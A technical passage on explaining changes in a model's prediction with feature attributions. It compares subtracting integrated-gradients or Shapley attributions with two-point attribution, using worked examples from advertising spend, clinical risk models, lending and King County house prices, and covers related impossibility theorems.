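Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero splits a product of two inputs equally between them. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* proves that the Shapley value agrees with integrated gradients on simple products, so the following numbers hold for both methods.

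| | Clicks | Cost per click | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution for the first week | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Attribution for the second week | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Difference of attributions | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Two-point attribution | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The difference of attributions assigns half of the extra spending to clicks, although the number of clicks stayed the same. The two-point attribution uses the first week as its baseline, so clicks receive no credit because they did not change from that baseline. The attribution of the differenced input explains none of the increase, because the model's output for that input is $0 \times 2 = 0$.

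The share given to clicks depends on the baseline. If the baseline has $b$ thousand clicks, subtraction gives clicks $2 - b$ and the cost per click $2 + b$. With a baseline of 5 thousand clicks, perhaps the average for similar advertisers, clicks get −3 and the cost per click gets 7. The advertiser would conclude that clicks saved 3 thousand dollars. The baseline's output cancels from the total, but the baseline still affects how the total is divided.

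The share for clicks is zero only if the baseline also has 2 thousand clicks. So Sundararajan and Najmi's suggestion for the refused loan, to give the baseline the same age as the applicant, also works for explaining changes.

Sun and Sundararajan also object that the result of subtracting attributions can depend on where a scale has its zero. Zero is a different temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so two analysts who each use a baseline of zero can divide the same change differently among the inputs.

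### An unchanged input that seems to lower the risk

Many classifiers end with a sigmoid, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, which turns a score into a probability. A risk model might compute $f(x, y) = \sigma(x + y)$. If $x$ stays at 2 while $y$ goes from 0 to 2, the risk rises from 0.881 to 0.982. The baseline is zero for both inputs, which gives a risk of 0.5.

In the earlier case, only $x$ differs from the baseline, so it receives all of the output's 0.381 excess over 0.5. In the later case, $x$ and $y$ have the same value and play the same role, so each receives half of the 0.482 excess, or 0.241. Subtracting the earlier attributions from the later ones gives $x$ about −0.14 and $y$ about +0.24, which sum to the output's rise of 0.10.

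In this model, risk always rises with $x$, and $x$ didn't change. A reader who sees −0.14 for $x$ could easily think that $x$ had fallen and held the risk down. The two-point attribution assigns zero to $x$ and the whole 0.10 to $y$.

The share for $x$ is negative because the sigmoid flattens out. When $y$ is zero, $x$ alone raises the risk most of the way to 1. When $y$ is also high, the risk is only slightly higher, but the two inputs split the credit for it, so $x$'s attribution falls.

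Shrikumar and colleagues give a more extreme case of the same function. When $x$ is 50 and $y$ is 0, the output is almost 1 and $x$ has a contribution of 0.5. When both are 100, the output is still almost 1, but the contribution of $x$ has halved to 0.25 even though its value has doubled. They warn that such contributions mislead when people compare them across inputs, which is one reason they prefer to explain the score before the sigmoid.

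In the risk example, the score before the sigmoid is $x + y$. Its attributions to $x$ and $y$ are 2 and 0 in the earlier case and 2 and 2 in the later one, so subtraction gives 2 to $y$ and zero to $x$, which did not change. In a deep network, however, this score usually contains interactions of its own, so attributing the score instead of the output removes only the interactions that the sigmoid adds.

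An unchanged input can receive credit even when the output doesn't change. The saturating network from the previous section computes the smaller of $x + y$ and 1. If $x$ stays at 1 while $y$ goes from 0 to 1, the output stays at 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives $x$ the full 1 before the change and gives each input 0.5 after it. Subtracting these attributions gives $x$ −0.5 and $y$ +0.5, while the two-point attribution gives both inputs zero.

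### The detour through the baseline

Integrated gradients adds up slopes along a line from the baseline $b$ to the input. Subtracting the attribution for $x_1$ reverses the direction of its line, so the difference follows a path from $x_1$ back to $b$ and then out to $x_2$. The two-point attribution uses the straight line from $x_1$ to $x_2$. Sun and Sundararajan describe subtraction this way and object that it doesn't reflect how the function behaves between the two cases.

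In the advertising example, clicks fall from 2 to 0 on the way back to the baseline and return to 2 on the way out. The cost per click averages 0.5 on the way back, so the credit for clicks falls by $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. It averages 1.5 on the way out, so the credit rises by $2 \times 1.5 = 3$. The net credit is 2, the same as subtracting the attributions gives.

We can derive the size of the discrepancy from Green's theorem, which relates an integral around a loop to an integral over the area inside it. The detour and the straight line form a triangle with corners at $b$, $x_1$ and $x_2$. For a smooth model with two inputs, the gap between an input's two shares has the size

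$$\left|\,\iint_{\text{triangle}} \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x\,\partial y}\; dx\,dy\,\right|.$$

The mixed second derivative inside the integral measures interaction, which is how quickly the slope with respect to one input changes as the other input changes. The triangle has an area of 2 in both examples. For the product, the derivative is 1 everywhere, so the gap is 2. For the sigmoid, it averages about −0.07, which accounts for the 0.14. The other input's gap has the same size and the opposite sign, because both operations have the same total. With more inputs, each pair adds a term of this kind.

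By this formula, subtraction and the two-point attribution agree when the baseline and the two cases lie on one line, because the triangle then has no area. For example, when both factors of a product go from 1 to 3 and the baseline is zero, both methods give each factor 4. When the baseline is close to both cases, the triangle is small, so the gap between the methods is usually small too.

A ReLU network can have a nonzero gap even though its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Its slopes jump at the kinks between linear pieces, and the interaction comes from these jumps. The saturating network, which has only one kink, produced a gap of 0.5.

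Subtracting Shapley values involves a similar detour. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that each order of switching the inputs is also a path, and subtraction follows these paths back to the baseline and out again. In the economics of sharing a joint cost, Friedman proved more generally that any method is a mixture of path methods if it is linear in the cost function and charges nothing for irrelevant demands. Cost sharing always starts from zero demand, so this corresponds to attribution with a fixed baseline of zero.

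### Additive models can curve as much as they like

An additive model has no interactions, so its mixed second derivatives are zero and the detour makes no difference. For example, if $f(x, y) = x^3 + \sqrt{y}$, with $x$ staying at 2 and $y$ going from 4 to 9, subtraction gives $x$ a share of $8 - 8 = 0$ and $y$ a share of $3 - 2 = 1$. The two-point attribution gives the same shares, even though both terms are curved.

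Sun and Sundararajan prove that if an attribution method is complete, linear in the model, and gives no credit to inputs the model doesn't use, then in an additive model it must credit each input with the change in that input's own term. Subtraction and the two-point attribution both meet these conditions, so they agree on every additive model and for every baseline.

According to *Delta-XAI*, subtraction fails because the model is nonlinear. For these methods, it fails only if the model also has interactions between inputs. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) also finds that interactions cause the difficulty. It approximates a model by a polynomial around the input. Terms involving only one input, including squares, clearly belong to that input, but terms that multiply different inputs together are hard to divide among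 them.

### Three requirements that conflict

Ideally, a rule for explaining changes should be complete, follow the unchanged-input rule, and give explanations that add up over time. For example, a nurse who adds the explanation of the morning's change to that of the afternoon's should get the explanation of the whole day's change.

No rule that depends only on the two endpoints can do all this unless the model is additive. We can prove this by changing two inputs, $x$ from $a$ to $a'$ and $y$ from $c$ to $c'$, in either order.

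1. Move $x$ first. Only $x$ changes in this step, so $y$ gets nothing and completeness gives $x$ the whole change, $f(a', c) - f(a, c)$. When $y$ moves afterwards, $x$ gets nothing. Adding up over time makes the total for $x$ equal to $f(a', c) - f(a, c)$.
2. Move $y$ first. Now $x$ gets nothing in the first step, and its total is $f(a', c') - f(a, c')$.
3. Both routes have the same endpoints, so the two totals must be equal:
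$$f(a', c) - f(a, c) = f(a', c') - f(a, c').$$

The equation must hold for all values, so the effect of changing $x$ doesn't depend on $y$, which means the two don't interact. With more inputs, we can repeat the argument for each pair while holding the others fixed. No pair interacts, so the model is additive.

The requirements conflict when the output is a product, such as spending, which is clicks times cost per click. If clicks rise from 1,000 to 2,000 and the cost per click rises from $1 to $3, spending rises by $5,000. Changing clicks first credits $1,000 to clicks and $4,000 to the cost per click. Changing the cost per click first credits $3,000 to clicks and $2,000 to the cost per click. An endpoint rule would have to credit clicks with both $1,000 and $3,000.

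Stern and Tettenhorst (2017), in *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game*, prove a version for players who join a group one at a time, which corresponds to inputs that can only be off or on. They consider splitting the group's value into one account per player, where a player's account changes only when that player joins, and by exactly the amount the player adds. Such a split is possible only if every group is worth the sum of what its members are worth alone.

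For all other games, the best-fitting accounts are the ones with the smallest squared error over all possible steps. In one example, Ann has a left-hand glove, Bob and Carol each have a right-hand glove (the names are added here), and a pair sells for 1. When Bob joins Ann, the value rises from 0 to 1. The best-fitting accounts rise by 14/24 for Bob, 5/24 for Ann, who was already there, and 5/24 for Carol, who hasn't joined. Because these accounts add up over any sequence of steps, they have to break the unchanged-input rule somewhere.

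Subtracting the two groups' Shapley values gives Ann and Bob a half each and Carol nothing. In this step, subtraction breaks the rule only for Ann, but its squared error over all the steps is larger.

### What each operation gives up

The table applies to integrated gradients and the Shapley value when the model has interactions.

| Operation | Complete | Unchanged inputs get zero | Adds up over time | Needs only the endpoints |
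|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution of the differenced input, zero baseline | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Difference of attributions, fixed baseline | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attribution of the output difference, entries collected | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two-point attribution | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Integration along the actual history | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Differences of attributions for consecutive periods add up to the difference for the whole period. If we explain the morning's change by subtracting the 8 a.m. attribution from the noon attribution, and the afternoon's change by subtracting the noon attribution from the 6 p.m. attribution, the noon attribution cancels when we add the two.

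The two-point attribution has no such cancellation, because its baseline moves. When spending rises from 1 to 6 thousand dollars in a single step, it attributes 2 thousand to clicks and 3 thousand to the cost per click. If clicks rose in the first week and the cost per click in the second, the weekly attributions add up to 1 thousand for clicks and 4 thousand for the cost per click. Both calculations account for the full change and give no credit to unchanged inputs, but a monthly report based on the single step would contradict the weekly reports.

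Budhathoki and colleagues, whose wage example motivated the unchanged-input rule, accept this drawback, and a method called Pairwise Shapley also has it. It may matter little when comparing two houses, where no sequence of events links the cases. But someone who compares house A with B and B with C might reasonably expect the two explanations to add up to the explanation for A and C, and in general they won't.

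When only one input changes, completeness and the unchanged-input rule assign it the whole change in output. When several change, the two-point attribution still depends on the method. For $f(x, y) = xy^2$, with $x$ going from 1 to 2 and $y$ from 1 to 3, the output rises by 17. The Shapley value attributes 5 to $x$ and 12 to $y$, while integrated gradients attributes about 4.3 to $x$ and 12.7 to $y$. Sun and Sundararajan prove that the two methods always agree only if the model is an additive function plus products in which no input appears more than once. Spending is such a model. For models of this kind, they also prove that only one method satisfies all their axioms, which include independence from units and zero points.

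For other models, the choice depends on which properties someone values. In *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, Friedman and Moulin trace this choice to two conditions on cost shares. Two of the three kinds of method they study are relevant here, and both are independent of the units of measurement. The family that includes the Shapley value also guarantees that a larger demand never gets a smaller bill. Aumann–Shapley pricing, the cost-sharing counterpart of integrated gradients, instead charges everyone the same average price when the goods are interchangeable.

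Fund managers often deal with interactions by listing them separately. Sun and Sundararajan describe how analysts explain why a portfolio's return differs from a benchmark's. One term covers differences in the amounts invested in each type of asset, another covers differences in the returns within each type, and a combined term covers the two differences multiplied together. When spending rises from 1 to 6 thousand dollars, the same approach attributes 1 thousand to clicks, 2 thousand to the cost per click and 2 thousand to the combined term. An unchanged input gets nothing, because both its own term and the combined term are zero. The combined term shows that 2 of the 5 thousand belong to neither input alone, which an even split hides, although Sun and Sundararajan complain that the term "does not yield any insight".

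### Following the actual history

With the full record of the inputs, rather than only their endpoints, we can meet all three requirements by integrating the slopes along the path the inputs actually took. Each input then receives credit only while it is changing, the shares sum to the change in the output, and the shares for successive periods add up to those for the whole day because the day's path consists of the paths for those periods.

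Sun and Sundararajan interpret any path as a series of tiny what-if steps, each changing one input. Most steps on the straight line between two cases pass through states that may never have occurred. An analyst who follows the actual path uses states that did occur, and so is less likely to evaluate the model on impossible patients.

Records contain readings at separate times, so the analyst has to assume what happened between them. If the analyst assumes straight lines between readings, the method is equivalent to computing a two-point attribution for each step and adding the results. Kim and colleagues' SWING also runs its integration paths through past windows.

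Using the history can also give two patients with the same earlier and later readings different explanations. If lactate rose before heart rate in one patient and after it in the other, lactate may get different shares in a model with interactions. A clinician might want this, since the order of events can be informative. But the order in the record may only reflect when the laboratory returned a result, and the shares can also change if the hospital starts recording twice as often.

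An input that changes and then returns to its old value can keep some credit. Suppose that clicks rise from 1 to 2, then the cost per click rises from 1 to 3, then clicks fall back to 1, and finally the cost per click falls back to 1. Clicks receive +1 credit for rising when the cost per click is 1 and −3 for falling when it is 3, a total of −2. The cost per click receives +4 for rising when there are 2 clicks and −2 for falling when there is 1, a total of +2. With noisy measurements, credit from many small changes that reverse like this could build up over a long hospital stay.

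Using the values at the start of the record as a fixed baseline solves only part of the problem. Inputs that have kept their starting value, such as a patient's age, get zero in every difference, and the explanations still add up. But an input that changed earlier and has since stayed constant can still receive credit. If clicks rose from 1 to 2 in the first week and only the cost per click rose in the second, subtraction with this baseline gives clicks 1 of the second week's increase of 4, compared with 2 when the baseline is zero.

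### What subtraction measures

The difference of attributions correctly measures how much each input's contribution has changed, relative to a fixed baseline. In the sigmoid example, $x$ accounted for 0.38 of the risk above the baseline in the earlier case and 0.24 in the later one, so its contribution fell by 0.14. It is a mistake to read that fall as the effect of a change in $x$.

*Why did the prediction change?* (Wang, 2024) describes a tool that uses subtraction in this way to help engineers understand models that predict brake pad failures in wind turbines. The tool ranks a model's features by how much their SHAP values differ between two dates. For one turbine, the predicted probability of failure fell by 5.5 percentage points between 10 and 30 January 2020. The three top-ranked features had all changed sign. One, related to brake pressure, went from −0.259 to 0.043, and another, related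 to lost power generation, went from 0.035 to −0.230.

Wang points out that features with identical values can have very different contributions, because a model's features usually depend on one another. Being near a bay may raise the predicted price of one block of houses but contribute much less for another block in a flood-prone area. An explanation that gave location no credit because both blocks are near a bay would hide this difference. Wang suggests that a large shift in a feature's contribution may be worth investigating if the feature's value and the prediction have barely changed. Researchers also use such shifts to look for interactions.

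The tool displays a feature's values on the two dates next to the change in its contribution, so an engineer can see whether the feature itself changed. The ranking alone doesn't distinguish features that changed from those that stayed the same while other features changed. Wang had not yet run a thorough user study, so it is still unclear whether engineers read the ranking correctly.

Both questions can be useful to the clinician whose patient's predicted risk rose from 10% to 50%. Suppose the model treats high lactate as more dangerous in older patients. The two-point attribution attributes the rise in risk to lactate, the input that changed. Subtraction may also show that age now contributes more to the predicted risk than it did in the morning. This is true of the model, but it does not mean that age caused the patient to deteriorate.

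### What counts as unchanged

Whether an input changed can depend on how the analyst defines the inputs. Sun and Sundararajan describe an advertiser who buys both search advertisements and cheaper ones on other websites. The price per click doubles for both, from 1 dollar to 2 dollars for search and from 1 cent to 2 cents for websites. Search clicks stay at 100, while website clicks rise from 100 to 10,000. Because most clicks now come from the cheaper advertisements, the average price per click falls from about 50 cents to about 4 cents.

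Spending rises by 299 dollars. A two-point attribution that uses total clicks and the average price gives price a share of about −2,397 dollars. Calculating a price share for each of the two kinds of click and adding them gives +150.50 dollars. Sun and Sundararajan prefer the separate calculation because both prices went up. If neither price had changed, the new mix of clicks would still have lowered the average, and the unchanged-input rule would not have prevented the first calculation from giving price a negative share.

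The same ambiguity arises with a moving window, where a reading keeps its value but moves to an older position, as the hour 2 reading did in the earlier two-hour model. A hospital model may treat an hour-old heart rate differently from the latest one, so a reading can affect the change in risk even though its value stayed the same.

Kim and colleagues illustrate this with an invented patient whose risk rises from 80% to 85% although no new measurements have arrived. The record repeats the last known values, and the rise is a delayed effect of earlier measurements. If every real measurement with an unchanged value had to receive zero credit, the whole rise would be credited to the repeated values, which contain no new information about the patient.

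Analysts can line up two windows by position or by clock time. In *AdaptiveDeltaXAI*, a paper on monitoring equipment in data centres, Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues (2026) insist on clock time because subtracting attributions position by position would mix readings taken at different times.

Subtracting attributions by clock time produces a different oddity. In the earlier two-hour model, $f(o, n) = n^2 + on$, where $o$ is the older reading and $n$ the newer one, if the readings at hours 1, 2 and 3 are all 3, both windows contain the same numbers and the output is 18 each time. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives the older position 4.5 and the newer one 13.5.

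| Alignment | Shares of the change | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| By position | Older 0, newer 0 | 0 |
| By clock time | Hour 1 −4.5, hour 2 −9, hour 3 +13.5 | 0 |

Nothing has changed when the inputs are compared position by position, but matching them by clock time gives the newest reading a large positive share, even if it only repeats an earlier value. Kim and colleagues criticise explanations of single predictions for crediting repeated values, but explaining the change still credits them when the baseline is zero.

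The choice of alignment matters only for an hour-by-hour explanation. Alignment only decides which entries of the two attributions are subtracted from each other, so it doesn't change the total of each measurement's shares over all the hours. Rajkumar and colleagues add up the shares over time to get one share per sensor. A sensor with a constant reading can still have a nonzero total if the model combines that reading with one that changed.

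## Whether complete and linear explanations predict what a model would do

Completeness makes subtracted shares sum to the change, and linearity in the model lets them match an explanation of the difference function. But a clinician who sees a positive share for blood pressure probably wants to know whether the model would give a lower risk if the blood pressure came down. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that for fairly flexible models, complete and linear methods can do no better than random guessing at questions like this.

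### Two models with the same attribution

Consider two invented models that predict a patient's risk of complications, in percent, from systolic blood pressure $p$. Model A is a straight line, and model B adds two ReLU terms to it:

$$f_A(p) = 10 + 0.5(p - 120), \qquad f_B(p) = f_A(p) + \mathrm{ReLU}(p - 140) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p - 150).$$

| Blood pressure | Risk under model A | Risk under model B |
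|---|---|---|
| 120 | 10% | 10% |
| 140 | 20% | 20% |
| 145 | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| 150 | 25% | 35% |
| 155 | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| 160 | 30% | 30% |

With a baseline of 120, completeness gives blood pressure an attribution of 10 points at a reading of 140 and 20 points at 160, whichever model we explain. If a patient's reading rises from 140 to 160, the difference of attributions and the two-point attribution are both 10 points for either model.

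If the reading falls from 160 to 155, the risk drops by 2.5 points under model A and rises by 2.5 points under model B, and the clinician can't tell from the attributions which model she has. Training data could produce a curve like model B's if doctors treated patients with very high readings sooner, so that fewer of them had complications.

### The theorem and its proof

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of an explanation as a hypothesis test. A user receives an attribution and must decide between two hypotheses about the model near the input. Here, $F_0$ is the set of models for which a small reduction in blood pressure lowers the risk, and $F_1$ is the set for which it raises the risk. Let $t$ be any rule that turns an attribution into a probability of choosing $F_1$. Its specificity and sensitivity are its worst-case probabilities of being right under each hypothesis:

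$$\text{Spec}(t) = \inf_{f \in F_0}\big[1 - t(\phi(f, x, b))\big], \qquad \text{Sens}(t) = \inf_{f \in F_1} t(\phi(f, x, b)).$$

A user who ignores the attribution and chooses $F_1$ with probability $q$ has a specificity of $1 - q$ and a sensitivity of $q$, which sum to 1. The theorem is that for a complete and linear method, no rule does better:

$$\text{Spec}(t) + \text{Sens}(t) \le 1.$$

To prove this, it is enough to find two models, one from each set, with the same attribution. Models A and B are such a pair. The rule chooses $F_1$ with the same probability for both, so raising its chance of being right about one model lowers its chance of being right about the other by the same amount.

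The general construction uses additive models, where each input's share must be the change in its own term, $f_j(x_j) - f_j(b_j)$. This share depends only on the values of $f_j$ at $x_j$ and $b_j$, so we can choose any shape for $f_j$ near $x_j$, then adjust it farther from $x_j$ until the two values differ by the required amount.

This requires two assumptions. First, the class of models must be rich enough to contain the bent curves, as piecewise linear functions and neural networks are. Second, the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood that the hypotheses describe, to leave room for the bend. If the method averages over many baselines, some must lie outside that neighbourhood.

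The counterexamples are models without interactions, so differences of attributions work best on them. Even on these models, a difference can mislead someone who wants to predict the effect of a small change.

Conversely, models that behave identically near the input can have very different attributions. A third model could match model A at every reading from 150 to 170 but predict a risk of 50% at 120. Blood pressure's share at 160 would then be −20 instead of 20. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports a related problem in trained models, where tree-based and linear models with equivalent predictions often had different attributions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different result, that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when several models fit the data equally well.

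### What follows for a difference of attributions

For integrated gradients and the Shapley value, the difference of attributions is a complete and linear explanation of the difference function, so it has the same limits in predicting what a model would do as other such explanations. In an additive model, the baseline cancels, and an input's share of the change is how much its curve rose between the earlier and later readings. This doesn't determine the curve's slope at the later reading, so a positive share for blood pressure doesn't mean that lowering it now would lower the risk.

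The shares still account correctly for the change, since the risk rose by 10 points under both models and blood pressure was the only input that changed. Returning the reading to 140 removes exactly 10 points under either model, as the share predicts. In an additive model, an input's share of a change always equals the effect of fully undoing that input's change.

With interactions, this guarantee disappears too. High blood pressure may be dangerous for a stable patient but protective for one with severe sepsis, whose pressure tends to collapse. An invented model might give these risks:

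| | Normal lactate | High lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blood pressure | 10% | 60% |
| High blood pressure | 40% | 50% |

If blood pressure and lactate both go from normal to high, the predicted risk rises from 10% to 50%. With the earlier state as the baseline, blood pressure's Shapley value is +10 points, the average of its effect at normal lactate (+30) and at high lactate (−10). Lactate gets the other 30 points. But restoring normal blood pressure now would raise the predicted risk from 50% to 60%. The +10 has the wrong sign for deciding whether to restore normal blood pressure because it includes the effect that blood pressure would have had before lactate rose.

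Bilodeau and colleagues' result concerns the worst case over a class of models, so it doesn't establish how often attributions mislead people about the models they use. If most hospital models resembled model A, a clinician who read every positive share as a reason to lower blood pressure would usually be right, but she couldn't know that from the attribution.

### Restricting the class of models

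One reply is that real models are less flexible than the theorem allows. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study how much less flexible models must be for explanations to be informative. Suppose we know a model's class and its prediction for one case. An explanation of that prediction is informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that was previously possible. This is a weak requirement, because ruling out a single pattern on a small region is enough.

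SHAP explanations fail to predict what decision trees of unlimited depth would do. The SHAP values for a case depend on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one input value with the case being explained. A deep tree can put each case in a finite sample into its own tiny leaf that avoids all those points, so it can produce any predictions on the sample without changing the explanation. The result also holds for additive models built from such trees, even though SHAP correctly recovers each input's term in those models.

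Günther and colleagues extend these negative results to any finite number of explanations. For a deep tree, explanations of two randomly chosen cases are as uninformative as an explanation of one, and the difference between the two explanations can't contain more information than the pair.

SHAP becomes informative if the trees have limited depth. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ different outputs, so requiring it to fit enough other cases limits what else it can predict. But this doesn't answer the clinician's question. Suppose one tree predicts 20% for readings up to 158 and 30% above that, while another predicts 20% up to 145, 35% between 145 and 157, and 30% above that. Both trees have a depth of at most two, and both attribute 10 percentage points to the rise in blood pressure from 140 to 160. Lowering the reading from 160 to 155 reduces the predicted risk under the first tree but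 increases it under the second. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but "by no means sufficient" for a useful explanation.

Other restrictions on the model do make it possible to predict how its output would change. If the model is linear in its inputs, dividing an input's share of the output change by the change in that input gives its slope everywhere. If the developers constrained the predicted risk never to fall as blood pressure rises, lowering blood pressure can't increase the risk. But the clinician would know the direction of that effect from the constraint, without any attribution.

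Limiting only a model's steepness does not ensure that attributions predict what it would do. Model B never changes by more than 1.5 points per unit of blood pressure, yet the attribution still fails. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a regression model with limited steepness in which the only relevant input gets a SHAP score of zero. That input is "relevant" in the technical sense that holding it fixed keeps the prediction the same, whatever value the other input takes.

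### Moving the baseline closer

A limit on how quickly a model's slope can change helps complete and linear explanations predict what the model would do. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider smooth models and methods that are complete, linear and give no credit to unused inputs. Each input's attribution then equals the slope times the input's distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If similar models also get similar attributions, the remainder is at most a constant times the model's greatest curvature.

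For a single curve, we can work out what this means for a change. Let $s$ be the share, $\Delta$ the size of the increase in the input, and $K$ the most that the slope can change per unit of input. The slope at the later reading satisfies

$$\left|\,f'(x_2) - \frac{s}{\Delta}\,\right| \le \frac{K\Delta}{2}.$$

If blood pressure rises by 20 units and is attributed 10 points, the average slope is 0.5. If $K$ is 0.02, the slope at the later reading is between 0.3 and 0.7, so a small reduction in blood pressure would lower the risk. If $K$ is 0.1, the slope is between −0.5 and 1.5, so its sign is unknown. A rise of only 4 units that is attributed 2 points has the same average slope, but the later slope is between 0.3 and 0.7 even if $K$ is 0.1.

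This is the argument for using baselines close to the input. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) proposes drawing the Shapley value's reference cases from the neighbourhood of the case being explained. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026), which explains the move from one case to another, evaluates the model only inside the box that has the two cases at opposite corners. That excludes irrelevant behaviour far away, but the box for our patient runs from 140 to 160, so it contains model B's peak. Any complete method still has to attribute 10 points to blood pressure.

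Without a known limit on a model's curvature, no distance between two cases is certain to be short enough for a linear explanation to predict the change accurately. Tree-based models have jumps in their output and ReLU networks have kinks, so neither has such a limit. Someone explaining a change also can't choose how far apart the two cases are, but any intermediate readings allow a series of shorter comparisons.

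### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly to complete it. For the patient with a reading of 160, one extra run at 155 distinguishes model A from model B. The gradient at 160 would also distinguish them, since it is 0.5 for model A and −0.5 for model B, but it doesn't show how far from 160 that slope continues.

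Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, query lending models directly. For each input, they compute the proportion of permitted changes that would turn a refusal into an approval. Their rules don't let an applicant change age directly, but linked inputs move together, so a longer account history also makes the applicant older. They compare the results with lists of the four inputs that score highest under SHAP or LIME, because lenders use lists in this format to explain refusals.

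On one dataset with a logistic regression model, 77.3% of the SHAP lists contained no input that could change the decision by itself. The theorem doesn't explain this figure, because logistic regression is linear before its final sigmoid and the direction of every effect is therefore known. Of the refused applicants, 22.2% couldn't get approval through any permitted change and 36.8% needed to change at least two inputs, so no list could have included such an input for these 59%. A single change could have helped the other 41%, and SHAP listed a useful input for a little over half of them, or 22.7% of all refused applicants.

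Some of the results with a boosted-tree model look more like model B. One applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 could get approved by changing income, but only by *reducing* it by at least 581. Another, using 99% of the available credit, would get approved at 66% but not at 55%. Neither applicant could learn this from a list that names income or credit use.

Direct queries take more computation than reading an attribution. For the boosted-tree model, Cheon and colleagues sampled 500 changes per input for each refused applicant. If at least 1% of the permitted changes to an input would lead to approval, the probability that all 500 samples miss them is at most $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. Their scores consider one input at a time, and searching over combinations of inputs would take many more queries.

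Another option is to train an explanation for the task. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learn a ranking of a language model's internal components by testing which ones preserve a chosen behaviour when the others are replaced. They point out that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply, because their method directly optimises the task and isn't bound by completeness and linearity. This doesn't guarantee correct predictions on other tasks, however. The method also has a drawback for explaining a change. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking intact, so the difference between two sets of scores needn't add up to the change in the output.

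## Tests on pairs of cases: house prices, earnings and simulated models

Property valuers usually price a house by taking a similar one that sold recently, called a comparable, and adjusting its price for each difference in size, condition or location. A two-point attribution similarly uses one real house as the baseline for explaining a model's predicted price for another. A standard SHAP explanation measures each house against a sample of many others, so comparing two houses means subtracting one explanation from the other. Xu, Chau and Burden tried both approaches on the same pairs of houses.

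### Choosing a reference case

In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly argue that people who ask for an explanation should choose its reference cases deliberately. If a student wants to know why grading software gave an essay a B+, the useful comparison is with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with every essay submitted. Most people never make this choice, and Sarpong and Commey count the baseline among the mathematical choices that users of attribution methods rarely see.

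Merrick and Taly prove that a Shapley value computed with background data is an average of Shapley values that each use a single reference case. If the background data contains $m$ cases $r_1, \dots, r_m$, the share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i(f, x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathrm{Sh}_i(f, x, r_j).$$

Subtracting two SHAP explanations therefore takes the detour described earlier once for each reference case, then averages the results.

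An average attribution can hide large positive and negative values. One of Merrick and Taly's models predicted 210 bicycle rentals for a certain hour. The hour of the day had an average attribution of only about 3 rentals because large values of opposite sign nearly cancelled out, but it had the largest attribution of any input in over 60% of the comparisons with single reference cases. Another model gave a highly educated person a surprisingly low chance of earning over 50,000 dollars a year. Education's average attribution was −0.01, but its attribution was −0.47 against one group of reference people and +0.08 against another.

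They also explained why a model had rejected a loan applicant with a default risk score of 0.28. When the applicant was compared with all applicants, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. When the applicant was compared with accepted applicants only, these attributions rose to 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution in both comparisons, at about 0.1, so the choice of reference mattered mostly for the factors with smaller attributions.

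### The King County house-price model

In *From Abstract to Actionable*, Xu, Chau and Burden (2025) propose two-point Shapley values, which they call Pairwise Shapley Values. Chau and Burden work for Zillow, a US property company with a commercial interest in explaining house prices, and Xu did the research as an intern there.

Their main dataset covers more than 560,000 home sales in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on sales from January 2020 to October 2023 and tested it on sales from December 2023. The median error was 10.6% of the sale price. They also tested models of polymers and of drugs against HIV, but most of the detailed comparisons use the housing data.

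Xu and colleagues compared seven ways of replacing the inputs that a Shapley calculation removes, and the choice greatly affected the attributions. For one house of 1,360 square feet, floor area had an attribution of −$97,000 with marginal removal, which draws the missing values from other houses regardless of the values that remain. The attribution was −$316,000 with conditional removal, which gives more weight to values that fit the remaining ones.

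These figures use different baselines, so Xu and colleagues converted them to a value per square foot. They took 500 random pairs of houses, subtracted the two attributions of floor area in each pair, and divided by the difference in floor area:

$$\frac{\phi_{\text{area}}(x_2) - \phi_{\text{area}}(x_1)}{\text{area}_2 - \text{area}_1}.$$

For the two-point attribution, they divided floor area's share by the same difference. They did this for the same random pairs, then repeated it with reference houses chosen for similarity, either by a general measure of distance or by features that matter to valuers.

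| Operation | Values for removed inputs, or reference house | Mean (dollars per sq ft) | Standard deviation | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | Zero | 95 | 250 | −0.56 |
| Subtraction | A typical value | 149 | 214 | −0.99 |
| Subtraction | Uniform over the input's range | 170 | 264 | −0.93 |
| Subtraction | Marginal | 172 | 239 | −1.08 |
| Subtraction | Marginal, from ten cluster centres | 260 | 270 | −1.24 |
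| Subtraction | Conditional | 234 | 244 | −1.35 |
| Subtraction | TreeSHAP, which follows the trees' own branches | 158 | 235 | −1.03 |
| Two-point | Random house | 190.5 | 135 | +0.47 |
| Two-point | Similar house | 189 | 139 | +0.38 |
| Two-point | Comparable chosen by valuers' criteria | 189 | 139 | +0.33 |

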